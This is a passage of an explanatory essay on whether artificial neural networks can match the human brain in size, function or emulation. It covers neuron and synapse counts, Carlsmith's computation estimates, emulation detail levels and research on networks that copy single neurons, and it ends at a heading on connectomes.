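# Can neural networks match the complexity of the human brain? The predictions and the evidence for them

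## What it means for a network to match the human brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that links many simple units through adjustable numbers and learns by changing those numbers in response to data. The idea came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons, the brain cells that signal to one another, as simple logical devices, and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned from examples. Researchers have compared such networks with the human brain ever since, and many have predicted when the networks will match it.

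Those dates are hard to compare because forecasters can use "match" to mean three different things. The first is size, where a network has as many adjustable numbers as the brain has connections. The second is function, where a machine can do what people can do. The third is emulation, where a computer runs a working copy of a brain. Two forecasters can therefore name the same year but predict different things. Evidence for one kind of match is seldom evidence for another, because of how brains and artificial networks work.

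### Neurons and artificial units

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals away. The axon ends in terminals that almost touch other neurons, and each such contact is a synapse. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, describes how neurons signal. A neuron keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside its membrane, which creates a voltage across it. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. They drift across the gap and open channels on the receiving neuron, which raises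 or lowers that neuron's voltage.

Neuroscientists use a single number, the synaptic weight, for the expected size of one neuron's effect on another through a synapse. The weight changes with the past activity of both neurons. Learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity.

An artificial unit is much simpler than a biological neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −2 and the output is 0. If the second weight is changed to 0.5, the output becomes 2.5. Training a network means making many small changes to its weights to improve its outputs. Each adjustable number is called a parameter, and the usual comparison between networks and brains matches one parameter to one synapse.

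The comparison leaves out much of the brain's biology. An ordinary artificial unit does not produce spikes or model time. Real neurons also respond to neuromodulators, which are chemicals that influence whole groups of cells, and some neurons exchange electrical signals directly through channels called gap junctions. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part in its computations. Some models fall between ordinary artificial units and real neurons. A point neuron, for example, ignores the cell's shape but tracks a voltage that rises with each input and leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes and the voltage resets. A network of units that exchange timed spikes is called a spiking neural network.

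Nobody knows how much of the omitted detail matters. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and noticed that their answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification captures everything important. Current data cannot settle this disagreement, so people can reach quite different forecasts from the same facts.

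The remaining unit of measurement, the FLOP (floating-point operation), is used for computers. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, so the two-input unit above needs three FLOPs to reach its total. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second, a measure of speed. Forecasts use both, and they are easy to confuse. By Carlsmith's figures, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could in principle classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second, but would need more than a day to repeat the training.

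### How many neurons and synapses the brain has

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues contains the counts that most forecasts rely on, as part of a survey of progress in recording, mapping and modelling animal and human brains. It puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain with only a tenth of its mass, and fewer than 1 billion are elsewhere.

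The total neuron count is more recent and less certain than its popularity suggests. For years, textbooks gave 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports finding no direct count behind that figure, and none of the senior neuroscientists in an informal survey could name a source. Her group then broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei that carried a protein typical of neurons.

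The count of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains, all from men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated how precisely four brains can estimate the average for everyone. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the standard error of the mean is 8.1 divided by the square root of 4, or about 4 billion. For a sample this small, the 95% margin is 3.18 times that, or about 13 billion either way, so the data support an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with a range for the mean of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, which might explain some of the difference, although within that group the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number. Estimates for the cortex alone vary more in relative terms. According to *The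 uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, three studies found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

For forecasting, an error of this size hardly matters, since computing power has grown by far larger factors. Synapse counts are a bigger problem. The best figure covers only the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in the brains of five young men, calculated by counting synapses in small samples under an electron microscope and multiplying their density by the volume of the tissue. The "±17%" usually quoted with this number is the spread between those five brains, not a measure of how far their average might be from that of people in general. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives a separate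 estimate of about 150 trillion.

For the whole brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. This range is weak, partly because AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found it on a website that gave neither a citation nor an explanation. The lower end also conflicts with the neocortex count, since even a neocortex two standard deviations below the 2001 average would have about 108 trillion synapses. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, AI Impacts uses a narrower range of 180 to 320 trillion.

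Neurons and synapses are also distributed very differently across the brain. With 164 trillion synapses and 16 billion neurons, the cortex has about 10,000 synapses per neuron. One large model of the cerebellum that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. If that is roughly right, the cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a few per cent of its synapses. A network "as large as the brain" could therefore mean one with a unit for each neuron or one with a parameter for each synapse, and these are very different targets.

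Whether a claim about size is true can depend on which synapse count is used. The chip maker Cerebras announced a "brain-scale" system for models of 120 trillion parameters, and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared this with 100 trillion synapses in the brain. But 120 trillion is fewer than the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone.

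Forecasters who estimate the brain's computation from its number of synapses also need to know how often neurons fire. In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from patients, neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline. During tasks, some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more.

### Doing what a brain does

Carlsmith defines a machine as matching the brain's function if it can perform any task that a brain can, where a task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, often with a time limit. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. The definition doesn't depend on how the machine gets from input to output or whether it is conscious.

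Measurements of the brain can support a claim that a certain amount of computation is enough for a machine to match it, but they cannot establish that a machine needs that much, because the two need not work alike. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. He illustrates the limits of such comparisons with a town that wants a new brick bridge. If the only existing bridge is also brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough, though a more efficient design might need half as many. If the existing bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equal" to makes little sense until someone says what the bricks are for.

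Matching the brain's function takes the right program as well as enough hardware. In machine learning, finding that program means training a network, which takes far more computation than running it. A network with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses might therefore match people at many tasks, while a larger but badly trained one might match them at none.

The standard also depends on whose brain the network must match. Carlsmith considers one generic human brain and explicitly sets aside a "superbrain" that could perform every task at the level of the best person at it. No human brain has ever outdone leading experts in every field, so forecast dates for AI that does so should be later than those for AI that matches one ordinary person.

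### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions of simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works in the same way. An emulation also matches the outputs, but does so by reproducing the internal causes behind them, at a chosen level of biological detail.

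Their example is a language model, a network that learns to produce text, trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever trace the memory had left, and would either recall it or report that it was gone. A diary records a tiny part of what goes on in a brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages, so the text cannot determine which brain did. This is a thought experiment, but the argument does not depend on how good the language model is. A longer diary would allow a better imitation but still leave most of the brain's state unrecorded.

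The term "brain simulator" is used more loosely outside this report. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), Schons calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some aspects of human behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, Schons writes that they are not simulators, because their architecture is unlike the brain's. The first usage fits this report's definition better, since the definition allows any architecture. But a general chatbot doesn't imitate any particular brain, so it is at most a partial simulation.

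"At a chosen level of detail" also leaves room for disagreement. An emulation might stop at point neurons, or go down to the branches of each cell, or to its chemistry. In an informal poll that Carlsmith cites, attendees at a workshop on the subject mostly placed the necessary level somewhere between a spiking neural network and the metabolome, the full set of small molecules that take part in a cell's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues try to narrow this very wide range with minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original. A model that meets the minimum may still be inaccurate. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons says any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity.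 No existing model has all of these.

A faithful emulation of a human brain would also match that person's function if it ran fast enough to meet the time limits and had a real or virtual body through which to sense and act. But a machine could match a person's function, including writing the code and reviewing the paper, without resembling a brain internally.

### The year 2022

A prediction that a neural network would match the human brain in 2022 would have been right about size. In April of that year, Ma, He and Qiu reported in *BAGUALU* that their system for training very large models on a Chinese supercomputer could train models of 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. That figure is above the estimate for the neocortex and just under AI Impacts' range for the whole brain. However, they demonstrated only the capacity to train a model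 that large, and their speed results came from a model with 14.5 trillion parameters.

The forecast was wrong about function. The system ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times the speed that Carlsmith thought probably sufficient for the brain's work. The hardware existed, but no AI program in 2022 could do everything an ordinary person can. The forecast was even further off about emulation. The system's 174 trillion parameters did not correspond to the synapses of any actual brain, and three years later Zanichelli and colleagues reported that there was still no synapse-level map of a human brain to copy.

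## Theory: how much computation the brain performs

Carlsmith's judgment that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain is based on several calculations, whose results differ enormously. Some count events at synapses. Others scale up from AI programs that do part of the brain's work, or start from the brain's energy supply or internal communication. All of them concern how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does, if the right program already existed.

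### Four methods

Even a perfect model of the brain would set only an upper bound on the computation a machine needs, because a more efficient program might do the same work with less. Establishing a lower bound would require showing that no program could do the work with less than a given amount, which Carlsmith does not attempt.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation that a model of the brain's biology would need. The method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore skip most of a cell's chemistry, provided that it sends the right signals. This method gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is an upper bound only if the model includes every process that thinking depends on.

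The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The shorter version of the study on Open Philanthropy's website uses the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, as one example. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the brain requires two guesses. The middle case assumes that sorting pictures occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or at most a thousandth of the brain, and that a classifier as good as a person needs 100 times more computation, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up".

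Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, are higher. Scaling up the computation used by neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The range is wide partly because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Functional estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. An estimate based on an image classifier may be too low, because the visual cortex does more than classify images; for example, it also helps to guide movement. The estimate may also be too high, because the classifier may use more computation than the task requires.

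The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If an ordinary FLOP on eight-bit numbers erases about eight bits, a 20-watt computer could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With today's multiplier circuits, which erase many more bits per operation, the limit is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

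This method is meant to give an upper bound, but the limit applies to a machine that performs ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may not work that way. In theory, a computation can be very complicated and still erase few bits, so matching the brain might take more FLOP/s than the limit allows for 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, and several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were confident that it is false.

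The communication method estimates the brain's computation by comparing its internal signal traffic with a computer's. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 18 to 640 trillion signals crossing synapses each second. Engineers measure supercomputers similarly, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a machine can follow the links in a large random network. AI Impacts converts the brain's traffic into roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to traffic as a supercomputer, which it had not investigated. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's traffic with that of a single V100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and judged the two roughly equal. That would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

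The traffic figure can serve as a lower bound only on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain neuron by neuron and spike by spike. The FLOP/s figures that people derive from it are neither lower nor upper bounds, because deriving them requires assuming that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to traffic as a supercomputer. That ratio reflects what engineers chose to build, and there is little reason to expect the brain's to match it.

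Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's work, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are his own judgments, and he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that experts disagree. He finds the reasons for an estimate below the mechanistic range stronger than those for one above it. For instance, neurons are noisy and many do similar things, so a model may not need to represent every one. Evolution also had to work with slow parts and a small energy supply, and could not redesign the brain from scratch.

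### The mechanistic estimate, worked through

At its core, the mechanistic estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes that reach each synapse per second and by the FLOPs needed per spike, which gives FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The table starts from values near the middle of each range and then changes one input at a time.

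| Case | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOPs per spike | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fewest synapses | 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Most synapses | 10¹⁵ | 0.3 | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Slowest firing | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fastest firing | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Simplest synapse | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 1 | 9 × 10¹³ |
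| Most detailed synapse | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 100 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Everything lowest | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Everything highest | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The middle of the range is close to Carlsmith's overall best guess of 10¹⁵. The synapse count matters less than it appears to in the table, because the top of its range has weak support. Across AI Impacts' narrower range for the count, the result changes by less than a factor of two.

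The firing rate is harder to settle. Carlsmith uses lower rates than electrodes typically record in human brains, because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he deliberately underestimated the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94, and an average of 1.8 would have used more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The recordings and the energy calculation could both be right if electrodes mostly pick up the most active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If Lennie was wrong and the average is 10 spikes per second, the middle estimate rises to 3 × 10¹⁶.

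The computation needed to model a spike depends on how much of the synapse's behaviour the model includes. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has studied the brain's efficiency, estimated that modelling this takes 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith's figure of 100 FLOPs covers this with a margin. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, where ordinary computer arithmetic uses 32 bits.

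These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many simulation programs instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an update every millisecond, the middle case becomes 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 10 FLOPs per update, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times the original result. Both versions model the same biology, so the extra computation comes entirely from how the program works.

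A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This adds a significant amount of computation, even though the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a program may have to update a neuron's voltage a thousand times a second but a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simple point neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the round number Carlsmith uses, that comes to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as the synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the channels in the membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for all of them.

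Carlsmith includes learning in the same range, although he considers it a major uncertainty. He expects neuromodulators, glia and the brain's other signals to add little computation because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or because their role in performing tasks is less clear.

The biggest uncertainty about how much computation firing takes concerns the dendrites. A point neuron model treats them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body, but real dendrites can produce spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce one another. Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested that these effects might add little computation. His reason was that dendrites branch like a tree, so each input belongs to one branch and the number of separate calculations cannot exceed the number of inputs.

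Carlsmith illustrates the argument with 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP per addition and ten for each step other than addition. A point neuron adds the inputs and applies one such step, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each handle 100 inputs and pass their results to the cell body, the total is 1,120 FLOPs. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

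This argument is weaker when applied to the main estimate, because the example counts every input at every step, while the main estimate counts only inputs that receive a spike. If a program also has to update hundreds of branches every millisecond, the dendrites could multiply the computation required by a hundred or more. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted accepted the argument from the shape of the dendritic tree, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

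### From groups of neurons to single molecules

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computation needed to emulate a brain, which is a stricter goal than matching a person's abilities. An emulation has to reproduce the causal processes inside the brain, so the computation depends on how much biological detail those processes involve. The report lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the FLOP/s for the eight in this table. Each estimate multiplies the number of things a model must track by the updates per second and the FLOPs per update. The report assumes 1 FLOP per update for groups of neurons, 10 for spiking neurons and 1,000 for the rest.

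| Level | What the model tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁵ connections | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and channels in small compartments of each cell | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² |
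| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | Also the condition of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁰ | 10,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where those groups are in the cell | 10²¹ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

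The figures rise because smaller parts are more numerous and because they change faster, so the model has to update them more often. Between the last two rows, the number of items grows by a factor of 10,000 and the update rate by a factor of a billion.

Point neurons fall in the second row, where the estimate is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range because Sandberg and Bostrom updated every connection every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived. Carlsmith also noticed an arithmetic error in their estimate: 10¹⁵ connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 updates per second is 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. A tenfold error is small compared with the gaps between the rows, and Sandberg and Bostrom called their own figures order-of-magnitude estimates that were "quite debatable".

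The 10¹⁵ in the first row matches Carlsmith's best guess but describes a different calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom got it by replacing the brain's neurons with 100 million groups and recording only the average activity of each. Carlsmith's calculation keeps every neuron and synapse and saves computation by ignoring the silent ones. Anyone who quotes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the requirement for emulating a person's brain is therefore using either Carlsmith's estimate for performing tasks or Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model that combines thousands of connections.

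Which row is right depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which details stop mattering. Someone emulating an old computer, for example, needs to copy its bits and the rules for changing them, but can ignore the electric currents in the wires, since small variations in a current don't change the bits. The brain may have such a level, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the chemistry. If it doesn't, small molecular events can always grow into differences in behaviour, and emulation is not feasible.

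The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap had no experiment to settle this. Most favoured a level between the spiking network and the metabolome, but two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include detail down to protein complexes. John Fiala, a participant, thought a spiking network was the minimum needed to capture what is particular to one person's brain, and that a full account would probably need the metabolome or something finer. Together, their answers range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

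### Memory and data links

A computer that is fast enough by these estimates might still be unable to run a model of a brain. Carlsmith counted only arithmetic and assumed that the machine would have all the memory and internal connections it needed. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that memory and internal connections, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain.

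Ten V100 chips can together perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but storing the brain's synapses would take far more chips. The larger version of the V100 holds 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex takes 164 terabytes, or more than 5,000 such chips. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and allowed eight bytes for each, to record its state and the neuron it connects to. That comes to 8,000 terabytes, or 250,000 chips, and most of their processors would be almost idle. Eugene Izhikevich ran an early simulation with as many neurons as the brain. He could not store the simulation's synapses, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step.

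Spreading the model over many chips also creates a communication problem. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, many of them connecting to neurons stored on other chips, so a single spike can require messages to much of the machine. The brain avoids some data movement by storing each synapse's strength in the synapse itself, where the signal arrives. A standard computer has to fetch the strength from memory, use it and often write a new value back. In 2014 the fastest computer on the TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark reached 23 trillion, near the bottom of AI Impacts' range of 18 to 640 trillion for the brain.

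### Training a network to copy one neuron

The estimates above treat a neuron as a fairly simple device. One way to test this assumption is to train an artificial network to imitate a neuron and see how large the network has to be. The best-known experiment is reported in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (*Neuron*, 2021). Beniaguev wrote the paper with Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and reprinted it in his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

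They first tried the method on a point neuron. They simulated two hours of its activity with random spikes arriving at 100 synapses. The network was given the spikes that had arrived at each synapse in the previous 80 milliseconds, and had to predict the neuron's voltage and whether the neuron would fire in the current millisecond. A network with a single hidden unit between its inputs and its output was enough, and its weights showed how quickly the neuron's voltage leaked away. This test confirmed that the method could find a small network when one was sufficient.

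The main target was a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, a large cell with long, branching dendrites. The model used thousands of equations to describe the cell's shape and the ion channels in its membrane, and the researchers simulated more than 200 hours of its activity. A thorough search of ordinary networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, found none that copied it well. A temporal convolutional network, which scans recent inputs for patterns in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each and an input window of 153 milliseconds.

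The seven-layer network's accuracy was 0.991, measured as the chance that it would give a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. The network also accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage between spikes.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate but pass much current only if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on whether neighbouring inputs on the same branch are active and, because the current lasts for tens of milliseconds, on whether they were active recently. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model and increased the remaining input so that the cell fired as often as before, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, given the previous 43 milliseconds of input, copied the cell equally well.

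The researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes to copy the two versions of the cell, and counted a score of 0.991 as a good copy. Networks needed five to eight layers to reach that score for the version with NMDA receptors. When the researchers placed synapses on only part of the dendritic tree, the cell became easier to copy as that part shrank. Both the receptors and the cell's shape therefore made the cell harder to copy.

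Carlsmith used an earlier version of the paper to estimate how much computation this would imply for the whole brain. The network's first layer has 1,278 inputs, 35 time points and 128 channels, so it needs 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers need 3.4 million of each. The total is about 10 million of each every millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is two million times Carlsmith's best guess and above the level he thought less than 10% likely to be necessary.

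Multiplying by every neuron in the brain overestimates the total, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, and the great majority of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs, very unlike a layer 5 pyramidal neuron. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But the modelled cell had only about an eighth as many inputs as the average cortical neuron has synapses, and adding the rest would increase the computation in the first layer.

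### Smaller copies

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model, ELM, that matches the spikes of the same kind of detailed layer 5 neuron, millisecond by millisecond, with a few thousand parameters, whereas the convolutional network needed millions. The main difference is that an ELM neuron has memory. It stores several values that decay at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell, so it does not have to reprocess the last 153 milliseconds of input at every step.

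If a copy has 5,000 parameters, and each one requires a multiplication and an addition every millisecond, the copy needs 10⁷ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ copies need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This rough estimate for the brain is 2,000 times lower than the one from the convolutional network, for the same kind of cell and at about the same precision. It is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combines a single-compartment neuron model, which ignores the cell's branches, with a small neural network that learns the currents flowing in from the missing dendrites. The combined model closely matched the voltage of detailed models at the cell body and ran up to ten times faster.

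Another approach models how real neurons vary. A detailed model fitted to recordings from a neuron always gives the same response to the same input, but a living neuron does not. Researchers therefore fit a set of models to each neuron and use the differences between them to approximate its variability. In 2025, a system called NOBLE used a single neural network to imitate such a set for one neuron. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method to an entire cell type, a class of neurons defined by which genes are active.

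Other researchers have started to use the copies as building blocks. One network in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) has only 110 units in its main layer. Each is an ELM neuron with its own parameters, five memory traces and a fixed selection of inputs, some of which come from the other units. A network like this has few units for its abilities because much of the computation happens inside each one, so counting units is a poor way to compare an artificial network with a brain.

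### What the size of a copy means

All of the layer 5 copies imitate a computer model of a neuron. Training a network on a living cell would require a record of its output and of every input to its thousands of synapses over hours of activity. No instrument can record all the synapses of one neuron at once or stimulate them in any chosen pattern, but an experimenter can do both in a simulated cell.

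A perfect copy could therefore reproduce any mistakes in the simulation. Druckmann told Carlsmith that it is not obvious that even detailed models of this kind capture everything a neuron does. The inputs are also artificial. Beniaguev and his colleagues trained their network on random spikes spread evenly over the dendrites, then tested it on clustered and synchronised ones, which it handled well. This shows that the copy matches the simulation over a wider range of inputs, but not whether the simulation behaves like a living cell under those inputs.

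A copy's size also depends on the kind of network used. Beniaguev and his colleagues called their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because they had tried only two kinds of network and a smaller one might exist. But they suspected that the bound was fairly tight, because their method had found the smallest possible network for the point neuron. The ELM result is evidence against this, since a network that could keep a memory needed only a few thousand parameters. Most of the millions of parameters in the original copy therefore reflected the design of convolutional networks, not the complexity of the cell.

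The amount of computation needed to model a neuron also depends on how accurate the model must be. Carlsmith lists several models that need less computation and did quite well by looser standards. In a 2003 study, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal neuron model, and a single-layer network explained 82%. In a 2018 study, a model using little more than addition and one non-linear step predicted the voltage of another modelled neuron with over 90% accuracy. These studies used different cells and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the seven-layer network, but they suggest that much of its size was needed for the last few per cent of accuracy and for timing each spike to the millisecond.

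Nobody knows how much of the brain needs that precision. Some sensory systems clearly do, such as the one barn owls use to locate sounds, where spikes are precise to less than a millisecond. Elsewhere, a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies so much from trial to trial that its average firing rate may be all that matters. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many places but not everywhere.

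The experiment showed that a deep network can do what the modelled neuron does, but this doesn't mean the neuron has the network's computational abilities. Similarly, as Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use a hurricane as one. Popular accounts have often drawn the stronger conclusion. For example, Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests that many of the brain's neurons might best be thought of as deep networks with five to eight layers each, and that if so, the brain's computational abilities are much greater than people had believed.

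Beniaguev and his colleagues also note that training can change the weights in all seven layers of a seven-layer network, while learning in a neuron mostly changes the synapses, which correspond to the first layer. The later layers stand for the cell's shape and its channels, which experience changes much less. A neuron might therefore be able to learn only a small part of what a seven-layer network can.

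They proposed testing how much a single cortical neuron can learn by teaching it a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models badly underestimate neurons, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that it would work. In the thesis, Beniaguev starts with a smaller task, which is to make the modelled neuron fire when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. Rosenblatt's perceptron, in its basic form, cannot learn this task. Beniaguev uses the network copy to work out where on the modelled neuron's dendrites the two inputs should connect. He describes the result as a first attempt and discusses the technical problems that remain.

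## Measurement: mapping and recording real brains

The networks at the end of the last section copied a computer model of a neuron because nobody can record everything that goes into and out of a living one. Whole brains pose the same problem on a larger scale. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and recordings of its activity. They need the recordings first to set the values that the map doesn't provide, and then to check whether the finished model behaves like the original. Researchers map wiring in dead tissue and record activity in living tissue, and they have made much more progress on the mapping.

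These measurements matter mainly for predictions of emulation. Slow progress in mapping is no evidence that a machine with human abilities is far away.

### How researchers make a connectome

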